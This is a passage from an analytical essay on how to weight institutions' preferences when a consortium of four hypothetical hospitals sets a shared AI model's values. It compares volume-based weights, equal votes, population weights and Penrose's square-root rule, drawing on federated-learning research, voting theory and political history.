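The choice of which records to count also matters. In the delirium study, weighting hospitals by their number of delirium cases gave an AUC of 0.843, better than weighting by all records and close to the 0.855 of a model trained on the pooled data. Only 8,900 of the 29,479 patients had delirium, and the cases were very unevenly spread. Otálora, Rafael-Patiño and colleagues (2023), in *Weighting schemes for federated learning in heterogeneous and imbalanced segmentation datasets*, also improved on federated averaging for stroke and brain tumour scans by adjusting the weights for imbalance between sites. Preference records may need similar care. If most of Hospital A's 60,000 comparisons concern cases on which every hospital agrees, the total is a poor measure of A's contribution on the contested ones.

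Under a weighted median, a site with more than half the records determines the result alone, as Hospital A does with its 60%. In the skin data, one centre has 53.4% of the training images. Malkani found that accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under the weighted average. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving.

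### More records do not make a preference better

All these studies predict outcomes that researchers can check, such as whether a patient developed delirium. The statistical argument applies to values only if the hospitals' preferences are measurements of one correct setting. If A wants 8 and C wants 2 because they disagree about what good care is, their preferences are not such measurements, and the argument does not apply.

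Suppose a single comparison estimates a hospital's preferred setting with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error is then about 0.01 for A, with 60,000 records, and 0.04 for D, with 5,000. Both are far smaller than the 6-point difference between A and C. A's extra records make it slightly clearer that A prefers 8, but they don't give the other hospitals a reason to prefer it.

Volume weights would not follow even if a correct setting existed and each hospital missed it by some amount. The four preferred settings have a variance of 5, and noise adds less than 0.002 for even the smallest hospital. If the differences between hospitals are independent errors around the correct setting, the best weights are therefore equal to within a twentieth of one percent. If the hospitals simply want different things, a formula for reducing error can't be used to choose between them.

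The argument still partly holds for a hospital with very few records. With 20 comparisons, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, which is enough to matter. The natural remedy is to collect more comparisons from that hospital, because a lower weight would penalise it just because nobody has yet measured its view properly.

### Whether contributors are owed more say

A second defence of volume weights appeals to fairness between the institutions:

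1. A hospital that supplies more records contributes more to the model.
2. Those who contribute more to a joint product are owed a larger return.
3. For a shared model, the return should be more say over its values.

Researchers in federated learning often accept something like the first two premises under the name of collaborative fairness, the idea that rewards or model quality should be proportional to contribution. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias. Of the 26 on collaborative fairness, only five were grounded in real uses. Their main criticism is that the field's definitions leave out structural inequality, including why some institutions have less to contribute.

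Whether it is fair to reward a hospital for having more data can depend on why another has less. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) compares two cases in which one hospital has fewer records than another. In the first, the hospitals have similar resources but one has put less effort into collecting data, so rewarding the other seems fair. In the second, the hospital with fewer records is smaller and poorer, and rewarding volume would add to its disadvantage.

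A hospital's record count depends on whether it has digitised its files, who funds it, and whether it can pay clinicians to label cases. Taik and colleagues note that data and computing power are scarcest at sites that serve minority populations or lack infrastructure. Hospital A has one preference record for about every 7 people it serves, while the rural network C has one for every 160. If a grant let A label another 60,000 comparisons, its weight would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 and the shared setting would move from 6.3 to 6.9, even if no hospital's values had changed.

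The third premise is the weakest. A consortium could repay a large contributor with money, credit or early access to the model. The other institutions would give something up, but this wouldn't change how C's doctors advise dying patients. C's patients took no part in the bargain, and A's labelling budget is an odd reason for them to receive different advice.

A more practical version of the argument is that a large hospital may refuse to join without extra say. Cao and colleagues found that large sites often gain little from a shared model. That may explain why a consortium would concede more weight to A, but A's bargaining power doesn't mean it deserves that weight.

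### How unequal the errors can become

Volume weights also affect how well the shared model fits each contributor. Donahue and Kleinberg analyse this with a simple model in which each contributor wants to estimate its own true value. Its records scatter around that value with variance s², and the true values of different contributors vary with variance τ². All of them use one shared estimate, weighted by volume. With N records in total, contributor j's expected squared error is

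errⱼ = s²/N + τ² × [Σ nᵢ² + (Σ nᵢ)²] / N²

where both sums cover everyone except j. The first term is noise, which is the same for all and falls as the total grows. The second is the cost of sharing an estimate with others whose true values differ. It is largest for small contributors, because other people's records make up nearly all of the average.

Donahue and Kleinberg test weighting by volume of data against two standards. Egalitarian fairness limits the ratio between any two contributors' errors. Proportional fairness allows errors to differ in inverse proportion to the data, so a contributor with a fifth as many records as another may have up to five times the error. Their errors would also differ by a factor of five if each contributor worked alone.

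For egalitarian fairness, they prove that if the largest contributor has at most c × s²/τ² records, no contributor's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. The worst case is a pair in which one contributor supplies n records and the other almost none. The large contributor's error is about s²/n. The small one's is about s²/n + 2τ², where 2τ² is the expected squared distance between two true values. The ratio of the second error to the first is 1 + 2nτ²/s², which equals 2c + 1 when n is at the limit.

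In their numerical example, s² is 10 and τ² is 1. The smaller contributor has 6 records, and the larger has 20, 30 or 40.

| Larger contributor's records | Smaller one's error | Larger one's error | Ratio | Limit on the ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.49 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 40 | 1.73 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 9 |

The smaller contributor would have an error of 10/6, or 1.67, on its own. It gains a little from a partner with 20 records, breaks even with 30 and loses with 40. More data from the partner makes it worse off because its own share of the average shrinks. The partner with 40 records also does very slightly worse than it would alone.

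Equal weights would not solve this pair's problem. In the same model, they give the contributors with 6 and 20 records an error of 1.04 each. That is much better for the smaller one, but the larger one could get 0.50 alone and would have reason to leave. Volume weights lower the larger one's error to 0.49, which gives it a reason to stay.

Voluntary membership gives small contributors some protection. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when everyone does at least as well in the consortium as alone, a smaller contributor's error is never worse than proportional. They describe what volume weights do and recommend neither standard.

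The protection nearly vanishes for values. If one comparison has a standard deviation of 3 points, s² is 9, and τ², the variance between the four hospitals' settings, is 5, so s²/τ² is 1.8 records. Hospital A has 60,000 records, so the limit allows one hospital's error to be about 67,000 times another's. The guarantee for voluntary members does not help either, because each hospital knows its own preference almost exactly and any compromise makes the fit worse. Hospitals that share a model for its medical knowledge also have to accept the shared values.

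The theorem concerns expected errors, before anyone knows who disagrees with whom. In a particular consortium, a small contributor may happen to want a setting close to the shared one. Hospital D has the fewest records and wants a setting of 6, so the shared setting of 6.3 suits it better than it suits any other hospital. Hospital C has twice as many records as D, but the shared setting is 4.3 points away from the one it wants.

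### Measuring contribution in other ways

Defenders of the contribution argument could measure contribution directly instead of counting records. The classic tool is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It measures how much the model improves when a given contributor joins each possible group of the others, and averages the improvements. The number of groups doubles with each additional contributor, and each group needs its own model, so researchers mostly use approximations.

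One approximation is FedCE, which Jiang, Roth and colleagues use in *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* to set the weights during training. It measures a site's contribution by how far the direction of its update differs from that of the other sites, and by how badly a model built without the site performs on the site's own data. The method multiplies or adds the two scores and accumulates them over the rounds.

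FedCE was tested on two tasks with six sites each, in which a model outlines part of a medical image. The score measures the overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 100. For retinal images, federated averaging with volume weights scored 78.3 on average and FedCE scored 83.1. Most of the gain came from one unusual site, which rose from 40.8 to 57.3, still well below the 79.8 it scored with a model of its own. For prostate scans, where the sites were more alike, the average rose only from 87.8 to 88.3.

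The same experiments cast doubt on the first premise of the contribution argument. Jiang and colleagues removed one site at a time and measured how much performance fell. The correlation between this loss and the site's share of the records was −0.40 for the retinal images and 0.03 for the prostate scans. With six sites, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. FedCE's estimates correlated with the loss at 0.95 and 0.93. Some of that agreement is expected, because one of FedCE's two scores comes from a model built without the site.

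*A robust privacy-preserving federated framework for kidney CT image classification* describes weights that combine a site's number of records with its model's accuracy on local test cases, so that a large site with a poor model has less influence. CGSV, a Shapley approximation that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, scores a site by how closely its update matches the combined update. FedCE does nearly the opposite and gives a higher score to a site whose update points in a different direction.

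In image analysis, researchers can settle such a dispute by checking which method produces more accurate outlines. With values, CGSV would reward hospitals for agreeing with the consortium, and FedCE would reward them for disagreeing. The distance between each hospital's preferred setting and the volume-weighted average of the other three gives a rough estimate of FedCE's second score. After one pass, the weights would be 0.38 for C, 0.34 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.03 for D, and the shared setting would be about 4.7. C would gain because its view is far from the others', and D would lose nearly all its say because its view is close to theirs.

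A full Shapley calculation would not avoid the problem, because somebody first has to decide what counts as an improvement. If the consortium tests the model against A's preferences, C's participation makes the model worse and C's contribution is negative, while testing against C's preferences makes A's contribution negative. Testing against everyone's preferences requires a weight for each hospital, and the calculation was supposed to provide those weights.

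## One institution, one vote

With K members, one vote per institution gives each a weight of 1/K, whatever its size. Each of the four hospitals gets 0.25, and the weighted average sets the model at (8 + 4 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 5.0, compared with 6.3 under volume weights. Because D supplies 5,000 preference records and A supplies 60,000, one record from D counts as much as twelve from A. In yes-or-no votes, every hospital has the same Banzhaf index at any threshold, so no member has less power than its share of the votes.

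Giving each institution one vote can be justified when the members are equal parties to an agreement, when small members need protection from large ones, or when nobody can agree on a better way to weight them.

### Equal parties to an agreement

International lawyers have long argued this way about states. In *The Law of Nations*, Vattel (1758) argued that nations are equal because they consist of naturally equal people and deal with one another as free persons would without a common government. He thought strength made no difference, since "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant". The United Nations Charter recognizes the sovereign equality of states and gives each one vote in the General Assembly.

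For hospitals, the argument needs three premises: the members are independent of one another, independent parties have equal rights whatever their size, and equal rights imply equal votes. The third premise is the weakest. Vattel rejected the idea of a great republic of nations with authority over its members. For him, equality means that whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for any other, and that each runs its own affairs. That right would let Hospital D refuse the shared model or override it for its own patients, but it is much less clear that it entitles D to a quarter of the say over other hospitals' patients. Even under the UN Charter, equal status does not settle how votes are distributed, because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block any non-procedural decision there.

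Madison (1788) suggests in *The Federalist 62* that districts of a single nation should have proportional shares in its government, while sovereign states in a "simple league" should have equal shares, however unequal their size. He thought the United States was partly a nation and partly a league, and could reasonably mix the two principles. Hospitals that can leave a consortium and keep a copy of the model resemble states in a league. If one health authority owns all four hospitals and orders them to use the model, they resemble districts, and this argument for equal votes mostly no longer applies.

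### Protection for small members

Madison also describes the equal vote as a way for the states to preserve their remaining sovereignty. This second argument assumes that large members would otherwise impose their preferences on small ones, and that equal votes would stop them. Madison concedes that the argument would be more convincing if the small states shared interests that were distinct from those of the other states and in particular danger.

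The hospitals fail that test. C and D supply the fewest records, but C wants a setting of 2 and D wants 6. Equal weights put the model 3.0 points from C's preferred setting, down from 4.3 under volume weights. They also put it 1.0 point from D's, up from 0.3, although D is the smallest hospital by both records and patients.

Equal votes can also let small members dominate large ones. Adams calculated in 1774, in *Diary of John Adams, volume 2*, that five colonies of 100,000 people each could outvote four of 500,000 each, so that half a million people would overrule two million. Any three hospitals can outvote the fourth on every question, whether the fourth is large or small. States seem to want other safeguards. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that 57% of organisations with majority decisions and one vote per state have an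 exit clause, compared with 41% of those that require unanimity.

### A fallback when nobody agrees on a measure

Adams recorded the delegates' debate at the first Continental Congress, where the American colonies met to coordinate their opposition to Britain. Patrick Henry of Virginia thought it a great injustice for a small colony to have the same weight as a large one, and wanted to weight each colony by its number of free inhabitants. Thomas Lynch wanted to weight them by both population and property. Adams doubted that anyone could establish the colonies' populations or the value of their trade, and did not think the delegates should take each other's word for it. Congress gave each colony one vote, and recorded that it could not at present "procure proper materials for ascertaining the importance of each Colony".

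This argument requires much less agreement about what institutions are. It rests only on the premises that the members lack an accepted measure, that the decision cannot wait, and that equal weights are the least arbitrary choice in the meantime. But the members may know enough to rule out equal weights. Hospital D supplies 5% of the records and serves about 3% of the people, and doubt about which figure matters more does not justify giving it a weight of 25%.

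The four hospitals have the figures that Congress lacked, but they disagree about which ones should count. Each can work out which measure would favour it, so more data may not settle the argument. *Designing The Multilateral Trading System* (2016) describes a similar case in the plans for an International Trade Organization after the Second World War. The American designers at first preferred equal votes because they thought these would serve the organisation's purposes better. When the negotiations went against American priorities, they proposed weighted votes like the IMF's.

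Equal votes adopted as a fallback can also outlast the reason for them. Thirteen years after the Congress of 1774, the states still had equal votes, and Hamilton (1787) was arguing in *The Federalist 22* for ending the practice. A consortium that adopts equal votes for lack of a better measure would do well to set a date to reconsider them.

### What May's theorem supports

Kenneth May's theorem of 1952 is the best-known formal result in favour of equal votes. It covers choices between two options, and proves that simple majority voting is the only rule that always returns a winner or a tie and meets three conditions:

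- Anonymity: the result depends on how many ballots each option gets, and not on who cast them.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the two options alike.
- Positive responsiveness: if a voter switches to an option that was winning or tied, that option wins.

Volume weights violate anonymity. If A votes yes and the others vote no, the proposal passes with 0.60 of the weight. If A and D then swap ballots, it fails with 0.05.

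The theorem assumes anonymity without justifying it, and does not specify who the voters are. Suppose the consortium has to choose between a setting of 5 and a setting of 2. A, B and D are all closer to 5, so the hospitals choose 5 by three votes to one. If the 3 million people vote instead, and all of them share their hospital's view, C's 1.6 million people outvote the other 1.4 million and the result is 2. Both votes meet all of May's conditions. Anonymity among people is easy to defend, because most of us think that one person's interests matter as much as another's, but anonymity among hospitals needs a separate defence.

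It also doesn't cover choosing a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The plain average and the median are both anonymous, so anonymity alone doesn't determine which to use. Neutrality also rules out requiring three of the four hospitals to approve any change to the model, a safeguard that a cautious consortium might well want.

### Sixteen times as much say per person

Equal votes for hospitals mean very unequal votes for the people they serve.

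| Hospital | People served | Weight | Weight per million people | Relative to C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 400,000 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| B | 900,000 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| C | 1,600,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| D | 100,000 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 16.0 |

D's 100,000 people get the same total say as C's 1,600,000, so each person in D has sixteen times the say of each person in C. A and D together hold half the weight but serve a sixth of the people. Hamilton objected to the same imbalance among the American states, seven of which formed a majority of the thirteen but held less than a third of the population. Requiring nine states would not have solved the problem, because even nine could hold less than half the population. He dismissed as sophistry the claim that sovereigns are equal, and expected the large states to revolt eventually.

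Defenders of equal votes can reply that this table measures the wrong thing, because institutions may have claims of their own, arising from their legal duties, their distinct traditions or their liability for what goes wrong. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of institution.

For hospitals, legal duties are better treated as limits than as weights. If the law forbids D to follow some kind of advice, D needs a model that does not give that advice, and a weight of 0.25 cannot guarantee this. Liability grows with the number of patients, so weighting by liability would favour C over D. Traditions fit the reply better, since a religious hospital's way of caring for the dying deserves no less respect because the hospital is small. But such a hospital mainly needs freedom to depart from the model for its own patients.

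Firms have a weaker claim to equal votes. A company's interests are largely those of its owners, staff and customers, and people could cheaply set up new companies to gain more votes. Equal votes make sense if the firms have taken on equal shares of the cost and the risk, but a firm that pays a smaller share could not use this argument.

The reply is strongest for states. A state makes laws for its people and, in a democracy, answers to them. Self-government may matter as much to a small people as to a large one. According to Adams, John Sullivan told Henry in 1774 that a small colony was risking everything, just as a large one was. But more people are at risk in a large colony, so Sullivan's point does not remove the objection. His point is also weaker where a government does not represent its people.

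A consortium could require a majority of both hospitals and people. Madison describes the American version, in which a law needs the agreement of a majority of the people and then a majority of the states. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) recommends "voting by count and account" for international organisations, a method from a seventeenth-century Moravian community that adds a second tally to the number of supporters. In the choice between 5 and 2, neither setting would win both majorities, so the model would keep its current setting, which favours any hospital that likes that setting. Hamilton also warned that when a minority can block a decision, the majority has to give way to get anything done. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the major voting systems and find them all unsatisfactory, because it is hard to combine efficient decisions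 with protection for members' legitimate interests.

### What counts as one institution

Equal votes give large institutions a reason to split. If A registers its research institute, teaching hospital and clinics as three separate members that all want 8, the consortium has six members and the average rises to 6.0. A's total weight doubles to 0.50, although nobody has changed their mind and no new patients have joined.

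| Change | Members | Setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | 5.0 |
| A registers as two bodies | 5 | 5.6 |
| A registers as three bodies | 6 | 6.0 |
| A and C each register as three bodies | 8 | 5.0 |
| B and C merge and ask for 3 | 3 | 5.7 |
| A new hospital joins and asks for 7.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

If C copies A, the setting returns to 5.0, but B and D each have an eighth of the weight. If B and C merged to save money, they would lose weight and the model would move away from both. Volume weights avoid these problems, because A's three bodies would have to split its 60,000 records among them.

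States have had extra seats in a similar way. Ukraine and Byelorussia were founding members of the United Nations in 1945 while they were part of the Soviet Union, which had its own seat.

An anonymous voting rule cannot fix this, because it treats three branches of A like three separate hospitals that want 8. The consortium has to check who its members are before they vote. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has rules for this. Its *Process Document* (2023) defines members as related if one controls the other, if both have the same parent, or if a contract between them affects their participation. Related members share one vote in working groups. This rule would put the four hospitals back at 5.0 after A's split.

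W3C has a different rule for the council that decides formal objections, where members do not represent their employers. If two members share an affiliation and cast identical ballots, the ballots count as one. W3C's *Minutes* (2025) record a discussion of what to do when more than two members share an affiliation, including a proposal that their votes cancel out if they disagree.

Ownership rules do not catch separate organisations with the same interests. In 2007 the Swedish Standards Institute voted on whether to support OOXML, a document format backed by Microsoft, as an international standard. *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) relays members' accounts that the number of voting members rose from 9 to 34 in two weeks, as many certified Microsoft partners joined. The newcomers had paid the admission fee, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing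 in standards vote* (2007), and the format won by 25 votes to 6, with three abstentions. The institute later annulled the vote, but the only reason reported in The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007) was evidence that one participant had voted more than once, not the arrival of the partner firms.

An ownership rule can also be too strict. A chain that owns a religious hospital and a secular one would get a single vote for two different views. Members can also overlap without common ownership. If D is a referral centre, many of its patients may also be patients of B or C. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the usual formula for combining groups into a population does not work when the groups overlap.

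Researchers in AI alignment have mostly studied duplicate answers. In voting theory, a rule satisfies independence of clones if adding copies of an option does not affect the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts this to training from human feedback, where the annotators are the voters and the answers are the options. Adding a near-copy of an existing answer, such as one with an adjective swapped for a synonym, should not significantly change the reward model. This protects against manipulation as well as accidental duplication.

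A consortium could try something similar with its members. It could define the similarity between two members as 1 − d, where d is the number of points between their preferred settings, or as zero if they are a point or more apart. It would then divide each member's vote by the sum of that member's similarities to all members, including itself. A's three identical bodies would get a third of a vote each, and the setting would go back to 5.0. The new hospital that wants 7.5 would raise it to only about 5.15, compared with 5.5 under equal votes.

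The analogy fails because agreement among voters is supposed to count. A second hospital that independently reaches the same view is another party that wants that result, whereas a second copy of an answer adds almost nothing. A rule based only on preferences cannot distinguish independent agreement from duplication. Under such a rule, three unconnected hospitals that each wanted 8 would share one vote, while A's three bodies could bring the setting back to 6.0 by asking for 7, 8 and 9.

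## Weighting by the number of people affected

Under this scheme, an institution's weight is its share of all the people the model affects:

wᵢ = Nᵢ / Σ Nⱼ

where Nᵢ is the number of people affected at institution i. The simplest count for a hospital is the number of people it serves. This gives A 0.13, B 0.30, C 0.53 and D 0.03, and the weighted average sets the model at 3.5, compared with 5.0 under equal votes and 6.3 under volume weights. Under a weighted median, C would determine the result alone and the setting would be 2.

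The scheme resolves the main objection to equal votes, that they give each person in D sixteen times the say of each person in C. But a consortium still has to decide whom to count, and whether a hospital with four times as many people should get four times the weight.

### The all-affected principle

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe the idea behind the scheme: anyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. They trace it back to a maxim of Roman law. For the four hospitals, the argument needs three premises:

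1. People should have a say in collective decisions that affect their interests, because they should be able to shape their own lives.
2. The model's setting affects how patients at all four hospitals are treated when they are dying.
3. Each person's interests matter as much as anyone else's.

On this view the hospitals have no claim of their own, and only pass on what their patients want.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why this might matter for AI in particular. If somebody could prove that 4 was the right setting, the hospitals could adopt it. But nobody has a proof and reasonable people disagree, so supporters of democratic methods want to justify the setting by getting the agreement of those affected. Steingrüber and Baum think this works only if a model's values can coerce its users and a vote would make that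 coercion legitimate. A model that advises doctors, who can overrule it, coerces patients much less than one that makes the decision.

The principle may also include far too many people. As Fung and Gray summarise it, Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't be used to draw the boundaries of an electorate, which was its original purpose. The objection is less serious for a consortium that weights people by how much the model affects them, because somebody with a one-in-a-million chance of ever becoming a patient would add almost nothing to any hospital's weight.

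### Say in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests, and strong feelings alone don't give someone a stake. One person, one vote is then a special case for decisions in which stakes are about equal, such as general elections. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* notes that some supporters of the all affected principle would give everyone affected an equal chance to take part, whatever their stakes, but finds the proportional version a better fit if democracy is a way of adding up interests.

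Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal power is disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with little to lose can overrule people with a lot to lose. They also argue that people have more control over their own lives if they have the most power over the decisions that affect them most. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates this with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who is in favour, and slightly to the other two, who are against. All three proposals fail if votes are equal but pass if votes are proportional to stakes, which gives everyone the result they care about most.

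A third argument is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proof that weighting each vote by the voter's stake always picks the option with the larger total benefit, if everyone votes according to their interests. Suppose 60 patients would each be 1 unit better off under policy X, and 40 would each be 3 units better off under policy Y. X wins an equal vote, but Y wins the weighted vote by 120 to 60. The total can give extra importance to benefits for the worst-off if the stakes are adjusted in the same way. The stakes have to be measured separately for each pair of options, since a patient may have a lot at stake between settings of 2 and 8 but very little between 3 and 4.

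One objection is that anyone who could measure stakes this well would already know the best policy and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that someone can know how much a person could gain or lose without knowing which option would benefit them. This distinction is realistic for hospitals, which can count patients facing end-of-life decisions much more easily than they can find out what those patients want.

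Another objection is that rich people would get more votes because they have more property at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that poor people have strong interests too, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, but they accept that some rich people would have more influence than some poor people. A similar problem would arise if hospitals measured stakes in expected years of life, because healthier patients would count for more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would deal with this by measuring stakes according to a theory of justice, which could give priority to the worst-off. Angell and Huseby reject this approach and think weights should depend only on how much a decision affects each person.

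The principle can also weaken the case for pooling values at all. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that people with no stake in a decision should have no formal say in it, so they favour local control of local matters. A's patients have no obvious stake in the advice that C's doctors receive. If the software can give each hospital its own setting, the principle offers little reason to average the four hospitals' values. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, similarly argues that even an ideal democracy would limit what people vote on, though not who can vote. The case for weighting by people affected is strongest where the hospitals must share a single setting.

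### Served, affected and represented

The number of people a hospital serves may be very different from the number the model affects. Suppose D treats many advanced cancers, and 6% of its patients face an end-of-life decision each year, compared with 2% at A, 1% at B and 0.5% at C.

| Hospital | People served | Facing a decision each year | Weight by people served | Weight by people facing a decision |
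|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 400,000 | 8,000 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| B | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| C | 1,600,000 | 8,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| D | 100,000 | 6,000 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The setting rises from 3.5 to 4.9, almost as high as under equal votes. But a single year may be the wrong period to count. Most people in C's area will eventually need end-of-life care, so counting over a lifetime would bring the weights back towards the number of people served. A hospital could also choose the count that favours it, or inflate that count.

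A third group is the people a hospital represents, meaning those whose views its reported preference reflects. This group can be much smaller than either of the others, and some of the people most affected are hard to include in it.

Patients' relatives may have to agree to ending treatment, and they live with the result. If dying patients have about the same number of close relatives at every hospital, counting relatives multiplies every Nᵢ by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. Counting them could still change the setting each hospital asks for, because relatives may not want what patients want.

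A model that stays in use for ten years will affect many people who are not yet patients. Counting them changes the weights only if some hospitals grow faster than others. Deciding who should speak for them is harder. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the power of people who can't represent themselves to whichever trustee is most likely to judge their interests correctly. For future generations, they think that trustee should be the electorate as a whole. Unconscious patients, who often have more at stake in end-of-life advice than anyone else, also need trustees.

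**People outside the catchment area.** If a hospital in another region later adopts the model, its patients will be affected by a setting that nobody chose on their behalf. If there were a million of them, they would be a quarter of everyone affected. The consortium could give them a trustee with a vote. Fung and Gray also mention weaker forms of influence, such as requiring decision-makers to review how a decision affects people who have no vote.

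### Penrose's square-root rule

Even when everyone agrees on whom to count, proportional weights may be wrong. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, trace the best-known argument against them to Lionel Penrose, who made it in 1946 while the design of the United Nations was under discussion. Penrose wanted every person to have the same chance of changing the final result. Applied to hospitals, the reasoning runs:

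1. The N patients of a hospital vote yes or no on a proposal, and the hospital casts a bloc vote for whichever side has the majority. One patient can change the hospital's vote only if the other N − 1 split evenly.
2. If N is odd and every patient votes as if tossing a fair coin, the probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose half of the N − 1 others, divided by 2^(N−1). For large N this is about √(2/(πN)).
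3. To change the final result, the patient must change the hospital's vote, and the hospital's vote must be decisive in the consortium. The probability of both is the product of the two probabilities.
4. The first probability falls with √N. For the product to be the same everywhere, the second must grow with √N.

A patient at Hospital D has about a 1 in 400 chance of deciding its vote, and a patient at Hospital C has about a 1 in 1,600 chance. C has sixteen times as many patients as D, but each is only a quarter as likely to be decisive, so C needs four times D's voting power to give its patients equal influence. The square-root weights are 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for D, which give a weighted average setting of 4.2.

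The case against equal votes is also weaker under Penrose's assumptions. In a yes-or-no decision, equal votes give a patient in D four times the influence of a patient in C, rather than sixteen times.

The argument assumes that hospitals cast bloc votes, that their patients' opinions are independent and evenly divided, and that a hospital's power matches its weight. The last assumption can fail. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* concerns the claim that, with a threshold of half the votes and under certain conditions, the ratio between two members' power approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of members grows. Four hospitals are too few to rely on this. Their square-root weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as the votes in the earlier Banzhaf example, where B had no more power than A when a proposal needed 6 votes.

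The Jagiellonian compromise, which two researchers at the Jagiellonian University proposed for the Council of the European Union in 2004, tries to solve this problem. It combines square-root weights with a threshold designed to bring power into line with weight:

q = ½ × (1 + √(Σ Nᵢ) / Σ √Nᵢ)

The compromise was designed for a much larger body, and its threshold for an EU of 27 members was about 61.6%. For the four hospitals the threshold is 77%, which requires 8 of the 10 votes. The Banzhaf indices would then be 3/8 each for B and C and 1/8 each for A and D, further from the intended shares than with a threshold of 6.

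### When hospitals report averages

Penrose's argument doesn't apply if each hospital reports its patients' average preference instead of casting a bloc vote. Suppose patient j at hospital i wants the setting pᵢⱼ, and the consortium wants to minimise the squared distance between the model's setting x and what every patient wants. With p̄ᵢ as the average at hospital i, the total is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (x − pᵢⱼ)² = Σᵢ Nᵢ (x − p̄ᵢ)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)²

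The last term measures disagreement within each hospital, and the choice of x doesn't affect it. Minimising the rest gives x = Σ Nᵢp̄ᵢ / Σ Nᵢ, so the weights are proportional to N and the setting is 3.5. The result is the same as if all 3 million people had reported their preferences directly.

Proportional weights also give everyone equal influence in this case. If one patient's preferred setting rises by a point, their hospital's average rises by 1/Nᵢ. Multiplying that by the hospital's weight gives a rise of 1/3,000,000 in the shared setting, whichever hospital the patient uses. With square-root weights, a patient in D would move the setting four times as far as a patient in C.

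In a bloc vote, a majority of one counts as much as unanimity, and square-root weights correct for this. Averages don't need that correction, and the derivation of proportional weights holds whether or not patients' opinions are independent. A consortium that combines average preferences on a scale therefore has a good reason to use proportional weights, though it might still want different weights for its yes-or-no votes.

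### How similar people within an institution are

When institutions vote as blocs, the right weights depend mostly on whether people in the same institution tend to agree. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) finds that, to maximise everyone's total expected benefit, a country's weight should equal the expected margin by which its people support the side it votes for. If 62% of a country's people favour a proposal and 38% oppose it, the margin is 24% of the population.

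Their example has three countries with 1, 1 and 3 people. Each person is equally likely to favor either of two options, independently of the others, and gains 1 if they get their way or loses 1 if they don't. Proportional weights let the largest country decide everything, and the total expected benefit is 1.5. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which let any two countries win and raise the total to 1.75. The largest country has three times as many people as each of the others, but they often disagree, so its majority outnumbers its minority by only 1.5 people on average.

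Barberà and Jackson then divide each country into blocks of equal size. People in the same block always agree, and each block is independent of the others. If blocks are the same size in every country, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights approach the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population. Dividing the hospitals' patients into blocks of 100,000 gives weights of 0.19 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.39 for C and 0.12 for D, which are close to the square-root weights. If all the patients in each hospital agree, each hospital is one block and the weights are proportional to the number of patients.

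Later work pursues other aims and reaches similar results. *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2007) compares maximising total benefit with equalising everyone's expected benefit. Kurz and colleagues study choices on a scale, where each constituency sends its median voter as its representative and the weighted median of the representatives wins. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) examines which weights bring a council's votes closest to a referendum of the whole population.

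| Aim | Source | If opinions within a constituency are independent | If they are similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | Barberà and Jackson; Beisbart and Bovens | Square root | Proportional |
| Equal expected benefit for each person | Beisbart and Bovens | Square root | Equal |
| Equal influence on a weighted median | Kurz and colleagues | Square root | Roughly proportional |
| Closest match to a referendum | *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* | Square root | Depends on expected voting margins |

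The second row gives some support to one vote per institution. If everyone in a hospital wants the same thing, they all win or lose together, and equal votes give them the same chance of winning as people in other institutions. Someone who cares more about equal prospects than total benefit could therefore prefer equal weights.

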